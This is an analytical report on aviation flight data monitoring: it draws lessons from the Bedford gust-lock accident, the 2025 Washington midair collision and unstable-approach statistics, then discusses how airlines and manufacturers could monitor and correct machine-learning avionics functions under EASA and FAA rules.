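The General Accounting Office's 1997 report, reprinted by Flight Safety Foundation, describes several corrections without naming the airlines. One airline found that its aircraft exceeded the descent-rate limit significantly more often on approaches to one runway at a US airport than elsewhere. It concluded that an air traffic control procedure was making pilots descend more steeply than usual. After the airline showed its findings to FAA managers, the approach changed. Another airline found more exceedances when crews flew visually than when they flew on instruments, and its training managers reconsidered how much emphasis to give each. The US National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) mentions a similar case that its committee heard about, in which airlines could trace exceedances to particular flight instructors.

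These accounts are believable because each connects a specific cause with a sensible remedy, but none gives the event rate before and after the correction. Even a fall in the rate would not by itself show that the correction worked. Suppose an airline flies to 36 airports and expects five events a year at each. By chance alone, the worst airport will have about ten. If the airline changes a procedure there, the count will probably fall back towards five the next year even if the change has no effect. A better test would be to change the procedure at half of the airports with high counts and compare them with the other half.

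The FAA intended its three-year demonstration project in the 1990s to assess safety benefits as well as costs. The General Accounting Office's account mentions no comparison group of unmonitored aircraft. It does include an FAA contractor's preliminary estimates of the annual savings, which for a programme with 50 aircraft were:

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fuel | $486,000 |
| Engine maintenance | $1,000,000 |
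| Accidents avoided | $165,000 |
| Cost of the programme | −$759,000 |
| Net saving | $892,000 |

For the third item, the contractor assumed, without measuring it, that monitoring would cut the cost of accidents by 1 per cent. That assumption turned an annual loss of $37,700 into a gain of $11,800 for a programme with 15 aircraft.

### Fewer events and fewer accidents

The project was also far too small to reveal an effect on accidents. The contractor assumed that airlines lost two aircraft per million departures, and its figures imply about 1,100 departures per aircraft each year. The 45 Boeing 737s at the first three airlines would therefore have made about 150,000 departures in three years. At the assumed rate, the expected number of losses was 0.3, so the airlines would most likely have lost no aircraft with or without monitoring.

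A rough formula shows how large a study would have to be. If researchers expect *m*₁ losses without monitoring and *m*₂ with it, over equal numbers of departures, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level when:

(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*m*₁ + *m*₂) ≈ 2.8

Detecting a halving of the loss rate would take about 24 million departures with monitoring and as many without. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take about 176 million in each group.

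Only comparisons between many airlines, or between periods of many years, can reach such numbers, and these have other problems. Stuart Matthews, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, said in its *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) that, according to data published in 1996, the airlines that had used FDM the longest had the lowest accident rates. He did not name the study. Even if he was right, airlines that started early may have had newer aircraft, better training or stricter regulators. An airline that already takes safety seriously is also more likely to start a voluntary programme.

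The same publication reports that in 2003, American corporate aircraft flown by professional pilots had 0.028 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while scheduled airlines had 0.313, even though corporate operators had hardly begun to use FDM. The Foundation was still looking for aircraft for a first trial. This elevenfold difference can't be attributed to FDM because the two groups differ in too many other ways, as do airlines that started FDM early and those that started late.

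None of this evidence separates FDM's effect on accidents from that of other causes. The case for FDM rests on the corrections described above and on the assumption that fewer events mean fewer accidents. That assumption can fail if crews learn to avoid events without reducing the risks.

### The skipped control checks at Bedford

On 31 May 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with the gust lock engaged. The lock holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. The jet ran off the end of the runway, and all seven people on board died. Before take-off, the pilots should have moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder through their full range, which would have shown them that the lock was engaged.

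AIN (2015) reported that, according to quick access recorder data, the crew had made this check in full on only two of the previous 176 flights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the omission was habitual. According to NBAA (2020), the American business aviation association, the pattern was discovered during the accident investigation through the manufacturer's monitoring programme.

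Ordinary exceedance detection could have quickly found the Bedford crew's habit of not completing the flight-control check. The event to detect would be a take-off before which the crew had not fully moved every control surface. In a later study of business jets, crews failed to complete the check on 17.66 per cent of flights. At that rate, and if flights were independent, the chance of a crew failing to complete it five times in a row would be about 1 in 5,800. An analyst would therefore have had good reason to contact the Bedford crew after five flights, but only if someone had defined the event and run the search.

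In response to the accident, the NTSB asked NBAA to find out how common the omission was. NBAA published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016). The project team pooled anonymous data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. It counted a control surface as checked only if the surface moved fully in both directions, allowing for sensor accuracy and rigging tolerances. Crews made only a partial check on 22,458 flights (15.62 per cent) and no check on 2,923 (2.03 per cent).

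These totals do not show whether many crews occasionally forgot the check or a few never did it. The aircraft averaged 379 flights each, so eight aircraft whose crews never checked could account for all 2,923 flights. An airline could have its gatekeeper contact a few crews who habitually skipped the check, whereas widespread forgetting might call for a better checklist. *Flying* reported that the reasons for the omissions remained unknown, largely because the data were anonymous. Anonymity made pooling the data possible but prevented the follow-up calls that a single operator's gatekeeper could have made.

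In the same study, the share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80 per cent before the accident and 1.47 per cent after it. With about 4,000 flights a month, this drop is too large to be due to chance if the flights were independent. However, the rate had peaked at 6.29 per cent in January 2013, well before the accident, and by the end of 2015 it was back at 2.03 per cent. The share of flights without a complete check was 17.66 per cent up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58 per cent in the three months afterwards. Some crews may have become more careful for a while, but the publicity had little lasting effect.

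All of these flights came from operators with a monitoring programme, and only 1 per cent of business aircraft operators had one. Even these operators' software may have had no event for control checks until the NTSB asked. Having a programme therefore does not guarantee that anyone is looking for a particular problem.

### The close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4 along the Potomac River, where the published maximum altitude was 200 feet, but the collision occurred at about 278 feet. Even a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33.

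Several organisations held records of earlier close encounters. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) gave Congress the board's full analysis, which compares these records. Two of the records below were available to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), the national programme through which American airlines and the FAA pool safety data.

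| What the record counts | Average per month | Use before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor it |
| Airplane and helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet | 65.6 | The FAA had the data but did not count encounters |
| The same, within 500 feet | 5.6 | As above |
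| Instructions from the collision avoidance system TCAS within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 15 | Available to ASIAS, which did not actively monitor it |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | 1.5 | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports |

The best-known figure comes from the first row. Michigan Public (2025) reported 15,214 encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, when there were 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport. In 85 of those encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

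The counts differ so much because there was no standard definition of a close encounter, which also made it hard to tell whether Washington was worse than other airports or was getting worse over time. The NTSB set up a group to document the data after early and later estimates conflicted (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

A large count also doesn't prove danger. More than 15,000 encounters had ended without a collision, which could have suggested that pilots were good at keeping clear of each other. A rough extrapolation would have been more informative. Encounters within 500 feet were about 12 times rarer than those within 1,000 feet. If each further halving of the distance made them another 12 times rarer, two aircraft would come within about 60 feet of each other, close enough to collide, about once in 25 years. With a factor of 8,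 as expected for randomly placed aircraft, they would come that close about once in 8 years. Pilots turn away when they see each other, so the true rate could be lower, but either estimate would have justified a closer look at a route beside an airline runway.

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had access to most of these records. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky operations around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that their reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule.

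The other organisations had less information. PSA Airlines reviewed TCAS instructions involving its own aircraft, often several months late, but had no access to the proximity data. The Army took no part in ASIAS and had no FDM programme for its helicopters. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft had triggered TCAS instructions in airliners. When one operator learned of this, it changed its procedures, which suggests the information could be useful when given to people able to act on it.

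Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without a statistical programme. After a near collision in 2013, their working group proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 next to the airport. The group also asked the FAA to mark areas of high collision risk as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data and to act on recommendations in its statement of probable cause. It lists the absence of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

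FDM might have helped, but it would not have been enough. Price reported that 49 per cent of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded an altitude limit at least once. The NTSB thinks Army analysts would probably have noticed this and looked for the reason, which might have led them to errors in the helicopters' altimeters. However, analysts who search for exceedances assume that the published limit is safe. If every crew had stayed at or below 200 feet, the Army would have recorded no exceedances, but helicopters could still have passed 75 feet below landing jets. Only measuring the distance between aircraft could have revealed that the route itself was dangerous, and a helicopter's recorder does not store the other aircraft's position.

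The FAA removed this part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asked the Army to start an FDM programme for helicopters.

According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a National Academies committee reported that controllers still assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations in November 2026. The committee had found the same deficiency in recordings from the day of the accident. The route chart now uses "should" for the published altitudes, which makes them optional in FAA usage, but the Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA makes them mandatory unless controllers authorise otherwise. An Army analyst would therefore find it hard to decide what counts as an altitude exceedance.

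### Unstable approaches that end in a landing

An approach is stable if the aircraft has the right speed, path and configuration by a set height. Otherwise, airline procedures typically require the crew to go around. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 per cent of these end in a go-around. At these rates, 4,000 out of 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would continue about 3,880 of them to a landing.

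The habit matters for runway safety. ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides, attributes 48 per cent of runway excursions to unstable approaches and 52 per cent to stable ones. Combined with the Foundation's figures, this makes an excursion about 23 times as likely after an unstable approach:

(48 / 3,880) / (52 / 96,000) ≈ 23

This ratio is rough, because the percentages may come from different flights and definitions. It also does not show how many excursions go-arounds would prevent, because a strong tailwind, for example, can both make an approach unstable and make the aircraft harder to stop. The Foundation points out that go-arounds carry risks of their own.

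Flight Safety Foundation began its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* in 2011 to find out why crews complied so poorly with go-around policies. Six years later, the final report still put compliance at about 3 per cent. The report may have repeated an earlier figure rather than measured compliance again, but it gives no sign of improvement.

Unlike in the Bedford and Washington cases, the industry had counted these events and publicised the result. Crews still landed, perhaps because most unstable approaches end safely and each safe landing makes the rule seem less necessary. Some of the limits may also be stricter than safety requires. If so, the airlines should have changed them, since a rule that crews ignore 97 per cent of the time no longer separates acceptable approaches from dangerous ones.

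### Which failures learned functions would inherit

The traffic detector is the system most likely to repeat the failure at Bedford, where the data existed but nobody examined them in time. If only 1 per cent of business aircraft operators had a monitoring programme, private owners of light aircraft are unlikely to do better. A camera could store images of every glider the network missed without anyone opening the files until after a collision.

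Airlines with an overrun alert already have analysts, but they would need events designed for the alert. The National Academies committee suggests that flight-critical software could report whenever it reaches a limit or an assumption built into its design. For example, an overrun alert could report every landing on which the aircraft slowed less than the alert assumed.

Data on both functions would be scattered, as it was at Washington. Suppose an overrun alert makes a dangerous error on 2 landings in 100,000, and 20 airlines use it, each with 27,000 landings a year. Each airline would see about one error every two years and could easily dismiss it as a one-off. Together they would see about 11 a year. To recognise the pattern, they would need a common definition of the error, a shared count and someone responsible for acting on it. The pilot of a glider that the traffic detector missed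 may never learn of the encounter, just as helicopter operators did not know that they had triggered TCAS instructions.

Collecting the data does not ensure that anyone acts on them. Members of the National Academies committee knew of organisations that had collected and analysed all the required data without visible evidence that this led to change. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 safety conference described this problem as being "data rich and insight poor". They recommended naming, before a system enters use, who is responsible for the model's performance and for following up corrective actions. They were discussing AI tools for safety offices, but the advice applies equally to functions on the aircraft.

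Crews are reluctant to change, but once engineers have corrected and approved a learned model, every aircraft that receives the update behaves differently from its next flight. The overrun alert still depends on crews acting on it, however, and before touchdown that means flying a go-around, which they avoid after most unstable approaches. They may respond better to a specific warning than to a general rule, as crews did to the genuine terrain warnings in the British study. An airline should therefore track how often crews follow correct alerts separately from how often the alert is correct. Otherwise it could keep improving a model whose warnings crews do not follow.

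Accident counts will not show whether a monitoring programme for learned functions works, for the same reason that they could not for the FAA's project. Its operators can instead test it with deliberate errors. For example, engineers could copy 20 recorded landings, shorten the predicted stopping distance by a fifth in each copy and mix the copies into the month's data. If the analysts find 16, the detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 94 per cent. The engineers could also measure how long each finding takes to reach someone with the authority to correct the function.

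## Who must monitor, who holds the data and who can correct the function

An airline that finds an error in a learned function cannot correct it, because only the design approval holder can change the model. The airline holds the flight data and knows its crews and routes, but the design approval holder may never see the recordings. Regulators divide responsibility for conventional equipment in the same way. The division causes more difficulty for learned functions because the design approval holder needs data from ordinary flights to find out whether its design still works.

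### The duties that already exist

Airlines run flight data monitoring (FDM) under the rules for air operations. The design approval holder's duties are in Part 21, the EU's rules for aircraft design and production. EASA summarises them in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Under point 21.A.3A, the holder collects and analyses in-service data, reports potential unsafe conditions and investigates them. Under point 21.A.3B, EASA determines whether a condition is unsafe, what action it requires and how soon. EASA then issues an airworthiness directive, an order that all operators of the affected aircraft must follow.

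The company must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it and must propose the correction. These duties belong to whoever holds the certificate, even if a supplier trained the network. An avionics maker that buys a traffic detector from a supplier therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the supplier's training data and engineers for as long as the product is in service.

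American law has the same basic structure. Section 21.3 of Title 14 requires certificate holders to report certain failures within 24 hours. Section 21.99 requires them to submit design changes when the FAA finds these necessary to correct an unsafe condition, and Part 39 covers airworthiness directives. But section 21.3 uses a fixed list, which includes fires, engine failures and the loss of more than one airspeed, attitude or altitude instrument. The list does not include a missed glider or an overly optimistic stopping distance. The European duty covers such errors more clearly, because it depends on whether a condition may be unsafe.

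Neither system gives the manufacturer a general right to an airline's flight data. Manufacturers usually learn of defects from operators and mechanics. This works well for a visible defect such as a cracked bracket, but if the detector misses a glider and the pilot doesn't see it either, nobody will know there was a failure to report.

### What EASA asks manufacturers to record and measure

Issue 2 adds two objectives for the company applying for approval. Under SA-02, the company identifies which data to record for the continuous safety assessment, which checks that an approved system stays safe in service. The data should reveal problems and gradual losses of safety margin, and show whether the design assumptions still hold, particularly those about the operational design domain (ODD).

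EASA refers applicants to means of compliance EXP-04-2 for the recording itself. This appears to be a numbering error, because objective EXP-04 concerns the function's confidence in its output and the recording provisions are under EXP-09-2. Under those provisions, the recording should contain enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and to follow trends over longer periods. Analysts should also be able to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, if possible, before it. For the traffic detector, that means saving images.

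Under EXP-09-3, those "entitled to access" the data should get them promptly and completely, with the tools and documents needed to decode them. EASA does not say who is entitled, so the airline and the manufacturer have to agree on this.

Under objective SA-03, the company defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the function enters service. EASA gives no figures, so the table uses invented values to show what a company might propose for the two functions.

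| | Runway overrun alert | Camera-based traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Design assumption | Predictions are right on average | The detector misses 3% of nearby aircraft with transponders |
| Metric | Average gap between predicted and measured distance from touchdown to 80 knots, on landings without an alert | Share of these aircraft that it misses |
| Target | 0 m | 3% |
| Threshold | 20 m | 5% |
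| Evaluation period | One month | 400 encounters |

The overrun alert is easy to check. If the error on a single landing has a standard deviation of 100 metres, the average over a month's 2,250 landings has a standard error of about 2 metres, so chance alone would almost never produce a gap of 20 metres. For the traffic detector, the threshold is 20 misses in 400 encounters. At the assumed miss rate, the company would expect 12 misses and would get 20 or more about 2 per cent of the time. If the miss rate doubled, the company would notice the change about 82 per cent of the time.

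Who can monitor depends largely on the evaluation period. A private owner who flies 100 hours a year and meets 20 such aircraft in that time would need 20 years to collect 400 encounters. A manufacturer with data from 500 such owners would need about two weeks.

EASA also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service. Suppose the manufacturer assumed that 1 landing in 10,000 would end in an overrun if the crew had no warning, and that the alert would miss 1 in 100 of these cases. That makes one unwarned overrun per million landings. If service data showed 1 in 5,000 and 2 in 100 instead, the rate would be four per million. The alert accounts for only half of this deterioration. The rest comes from where and how airlines are landing, which the airlines may be better placed to change.

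### A maintenance task as a model

For aircraft, EASA says that applicants could meet SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. A certification maintenance requirement is a scheduled task that becomes mandatory when the authority approves the design. It is usually meant to find a failure that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a broken backup valve. A candidate is one that the safety analysis has proposed but nobody has yet confirmed is necessary.

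The interval between checks determines how long a failure can stay hidden. If a valve fails at a rate of *λ* per hour and mechanics check it every *T* hours, the average probability that it is broken at any moment is roughly:

*λ* × *T* / 2

With one failure per 100,000 hours and a check every 1,000 hours, that is 0.5 per cent. Halving the interval halves the risk.

EASA does not explain how this would work for a learned function, but the scheduled task could be to download the data and calculate the metrics. Because a certification maintenance requirement binds the operator, it might also oblige owners to deliver data that no FDM rule requires them to collect. The formula needs a correction because it assumes that failures start at random times. A defect in a new model is present from installation and stays hidden for the whole interval, so the first check after an update should come early.

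Provision ORG-03 makes these objectives a continuing duty. The organisation should have a process for collecting the data, analysing them for risks and resolving the problems it finds, and should take account of users' feedback on the system. Under ORG-05, it should also give suppliers, users and others a way to report possible faults. For example, a glider pilot could report a near miss with an aircraft whose detector had shown nothing.

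### Whether the rules call for flight data monitoring

In Issue 2, EASA mentions flight data monitoring (FDM) only as an example of monitoring by the airline. It distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The airline monitors whether its crews use the function safely, for example by collecting the function's parameters through an FDM programme. The manufacturer monitors whether the function behaves as expected, for example by checking for drift in the inputs. Accident investigators reconstruct what happened and need crash-protected data. One recording system may serve several of these uses, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one built into the function.

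EASA names no existing programme for the manufacturer's part of the monitoring. But the manufacturer is also supposed to look for problems in how people interact with the system, so both it and the airline need data on how crews respond to alerts. If each company collects this data separately, crews have to trust two sets of access rules.

The FDM rules do not close this gap. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2025), the decision that revised the FDM guidance, is addressed to operators and places no duty on manufacturers. A link is still possible, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its AI rulemaking, lists the regulations on both initial airworthiness and air operations among those EASA intends to amend.

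### The state of the rules in late 2026

Two newer European texts build on Issue 2 of the concept paper. One is a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), a formal draft of new rules, and the other is the next issue of the concept paper. EASA (2026) summarised all three texts in a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators.

| | Issue 2 | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2024 | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
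| Form | Guidance | Draft specifications | Draft guidance |
| Scope | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | AI that assists people or works with them, in any part of aviation | Adds other kinds of AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement |
| Status in early December 2026 | Latest final issue | Comments closed, no final version | Comments closed, no final version |

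The comment period for the NPA closed in March, and Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA would respond to the comments next. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to each part of aviation. Waller writes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that this phase of EASA's work runs until 2027.

The NPA would turn the monitoring of AI systems from guidance into a requirement. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Systems could not learn during operation, and companies could introduce new models only through controlled, documented changes. The second proposal will matter more to how airlines and manufacturers divide the work, because it will connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each.

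The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that Proposed Issue 3 allows for "shadow operations", in which a system gathers experience on real flights. If the overrun alert ran this way, without showing its output to the crew, their reactions could no longer hide whether it was right.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with less critical uses. It sets out the agency's plans but places no monitoring duties on manufacturers.

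The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint group of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE is writing a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists it as open for consultation in 2025. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) still described the SAE version as forthcoming.

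The EU's AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Its Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* explains that this section covers Articles 8 to 15, including Article 12 on record-keeping. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The section does not include Article 26, which requires users to monitor a system and keep its logs, or Article 72, which requires the provider to monitor it after sale. Aviation rules must therefore take the logging requirement into account, while monitoring by the manufacturer is still governed by Part 21.

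EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council gave final approval to a simplified version of the Act in June 2026. New rules apply from 2 December, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026). One aim of the proposal was to drop a standard plan for monitoring after sale. This makes little difference to aircraft, because Article 72 was never the main source of the duty to monitor them.

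Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The detector was expected to be an early test of these ideas, but no such approval was public by early December, so there is no published experience of how the assessment works in practice.

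### Existing routes for sharing data

Several programmes already share flight data beyond the airline that collected them. Besides the American ASIAS, they include Data4Safety, a voluntary European programme led by EASA, which combines flight data with safety reports, weather and other data. The airline association IATA runs the Flight Data eXchange, in which airlines compare their event rates with those of other members. An airline could learn, for example, that it gets twice as many overrun alerts at one airport as other airlines do.

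These pools could help analysts recognise a pattern but would rarely let them explain it. They contain standard parameters and events but not the model version or the predicted stopping point, and because identifying details are removed, it is hard to trace a flight and rerun the model. Someone also has to look for the problem, as the case of Washington showed, where the ASIAS data went unmonitored.

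Manufacturers run their own data platforms. Airlines that use Airbus's Skywise share maintenance and operational data, and in return get comparisons with other fleets and predictions of when parts will fail. Adding 20 values from an overrun alert would be a small extension of such a platform. A fleet platform would be less useful for the traffic detector, because its first users are private pilots, who don't have an airline's data connections.

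Engine monitoring is the closest precedent for a manufacturer monitoring its own product in service. The aircraft transmits short summaries of temperature, shaft speed, fuel flow and vibration, typically during take-off and cruise. Analysts compare these values with a model of a healthy engine under the same conditions. If the model predicts an exhaust gas temperature of 850 degrees and measurements rise from 850 to 870 over 300 flights, the engine is probably wearing. Comparing predictions with measurements in this way would also suit the overrun alert.

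Engine monitoring works partly because many airlines pay the engine maker a fixed amount per flight hour for maintenance, so the maker saves money by finding wear early. A company that sells an overrun alert for a single payment has no such incentive. Engine data are also less sensitive because they reveal less about how individual pilots respond to warnings.

Pilots may object if manufacturers collect data on learned functions in the same way. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, opposes manufacturers pooling pilots' data for commercial purposes. It wants collective consent, compensation and a rule that the data be used only for the system as originally certified. Under that rule, a manufacturer could check whether an approved overrun alert still works, but might not be allowed to train the alert's successor on the same landings, even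 though such training may be necessary to correct a defect. An agreement on monitoring should therefore state whether the manufacturer may use the recordings for training, and for which products.

### From a missed glider to a corrected model

In this invented example, the maker of a traffic detector collects images from 500 light aircraft. Its engineers notice several clips in which the network first detects a white glider just as the glider passes from bright cloud to blue sky. They check that the lenses were clean and the software was current, then run the network on every saved image of a glider. It misses 90 per cent of gliders against bright cloud and 5 per cent against blue sky.

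The company must first decide whether this might be an unsafe condition, which would start the 72-hour limit. Pilots who rely on the detector may look out less carefully, so the company can't assume that a miss leaves them no worse off than without it, even though the detector only supplements their own lookout. Suppose a pilot without the detector fails to see 40 per cent of gliders in time, and a pilot who partly relies on it fails to see 50 per cent. If the detector's misses are independent of the pilot's, its 90 per cent miss rate against cloud means that together they miss 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent, of those gliders. That is worse than the 40 per cent for a pilot alone, so the company should report the problem.

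The next decision is what to do until a new model is ready. If a fifth of gliders appear against cloud and the fleet meets 2,500 gliders a year, the options compare as follows.

| Action | Share missed by both pilot and detector | Gliders per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 275 |
| Warn pilots, who then look as carefully against cloud as they would without the detector | 9.2% | 230 |
| Switch the detector off | 40% | 1,000 |
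| Install a new model that misses 10% against cloud | 3% | 75 |

Switching off the detector is by far the worst choice because it also removes the help it gives in spotting aircraft against blue sky. To reduce risk, EASA suggests, among other things, letting users switch a function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them. That suits a detector that reports clouds as aircraft much better than one that misses gliders.

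A notice to pilots is quick and costs little. It should describe the condition in terms a pilot can recognise, such as "white gliders against bright cloud", and explain what to do. The company can also propose an operating limitation in the flight manual, for example that pilots must not rely on the detector near gliding sites on cloudy days. A limitation is binding, but nobody can easily check whether a private pilot follows it. If the condition is unsafe, EASA can make the notice or limitation mandatory through an airworthiness directive before a permanent correction exists.

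The new model takes longer because the company has to collect or stage more images of gliders against cloud, label them, retrain the network and test it. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the new version misses fewer than 1 in 20 of these gliders, the company needs 59 encounters without a miss, because a network that missed 1 in 20 would have just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95^59) of detecting all 59. The company also has to repeat the earlier tests, since retraining can change the output for any image. If the new network corrects 25 of the old one's misses but introduces 10 new ones, the engineers need to know whether those 10 have something in common.

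The changed design then needs approval. European rules classify design changes as minor or major, and an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself. This distinction is hard to apply to a retrained network, because a small change in the training data can alter every weight. A reasonable test would be how much the outputs change across the ODD, rather than how many weights change.

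Some functions allow a narrower correction. Christensen and colleagues combined a network with a small lookup table for collision avoidance. The network reproduced at least 97 per cent of a large table of correct manoeuvres, and the small table stored the right answers for the rest. Together they matched the original table at every grid point. Engineers could correct an error in such a system by adding an entry, without changing any other output. For the overrun alert, which has about a dozen inputs, they might override the network on one type of wet runway. The method cannot correct the traffic detector, because nobody can list the right answer for every possible image.

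Finally, maintenance staff install the new version on each aircraft. Airlines might do this within weeks, but some private owners would put it off if it were optional. An airworthiness directive sets a deadline, after which it is illegal to fly the aircraft without the correction. The company should then use the recorded model versions to count the aircraft that still have the old network, and use the glider encounters to check whether the new one performs as the tests predicted.

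### Correcting a fleet and retraining pilots

Airlines correct most FDM findings one crew at a time. If 100 of an airline's 2,000 pilots brake too late, trainers may need a year to reach them all, and some will start braking late again. Some business-jet crews may have similarly returned to old habits with control checks after the Bedford accident.

A defect in a model is present in the whole fleet, but one good update can remove it permanently. A bad update can do more harm than any single training mistake because it replaces the old behaviour in every aircraft.

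A company could limit this danger by updating a few aircraft first. In the glider example, suppose it installs the new version on 50 aircraft. They meet about 83 transponder-equipped aircraft a month, so the company needs nearly five months to collect the 400 encounters for its usual check. During that time, the other 450 aircraft keep the known defect. Even if their pilots follow the notice, the pilots and detectors together would miss about 55 more gliders than they would with the new model.

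Running the new network on saved images from the whole fleet would take days instead of months. But this test is incomplete, since many of those images exist only because the old network detected something. The company could combine the two methods by testing on saved images, then installing the update on a few aircraft for several weeks to find gross faults before updating the rest. If the old version had only a minor defect, the company could wait longer.

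### Who should run the monitoring

An airline has the best information about its own flights. It can ask the crew what they saw, look up the runway condition and recognise when a new approach procedure explains a change. Airlines already have analysts and agreements with pilots, so the quickest way to start monitoring the overrun alert is to have them do it. But an airline generally cannot rerun the model, and it sees too few rare errors to recognise a pattern.

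A manufacturer can combine cases from many airlines, and it has the model, the development data and the engineers needed to correct the model. It also has a commercial reason to collect data, because a good record in service could open a larger market. EASA will initially accept learned components only below the two highest assurance levels, which apply to the most critical functions, and will reconsider this limit after gaining experience. But the manufacturer also has a reason to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour, both to win that larger market and because admitting a defect is expensive.

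A shared body, such as an extended ASIAS or Data4Safety, would have less reason than a manufacturer to protect one product. It could compare several manufacturers' functions and find, for example, that they all fail on the same kind of runway. However, it would not work directly with the crew or the model, and it could ask a company to investigate but could not correct the function itself. Its members would first have to agree on common definitions and fund enough analysts. It would also have little to compare while only one or two learned functions are in service.

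For the overrun alert, the airline and the manufacturer should probably divide the work. The airline would calculate the difference between predicted and measured stopping performance on every landing, validate the unusual cases and handle all contact with crews. It would send the results to the manufacturer with the model version, inputs and runway condition, but without crew names. The manufacturer would combine the results from all airlines, compare them with the thresholds set before approval and correct the model. Approval of the model should depend on the manufacturer having agreements that secure enough of this data, because otherwise it could meet its duty to analyse data while receiving very little.

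Most owners have no safety office, so the traffic detector's manufacturer has to do nearly everything, which makes outside checks more important. The regulator could select 400 recorded encounters at random and have independent reviewers label them without seeing the manufacturer's results. If the manufacturer had counted 12 misses and the reviewers found 24, they could go through the disputed images together one by one.
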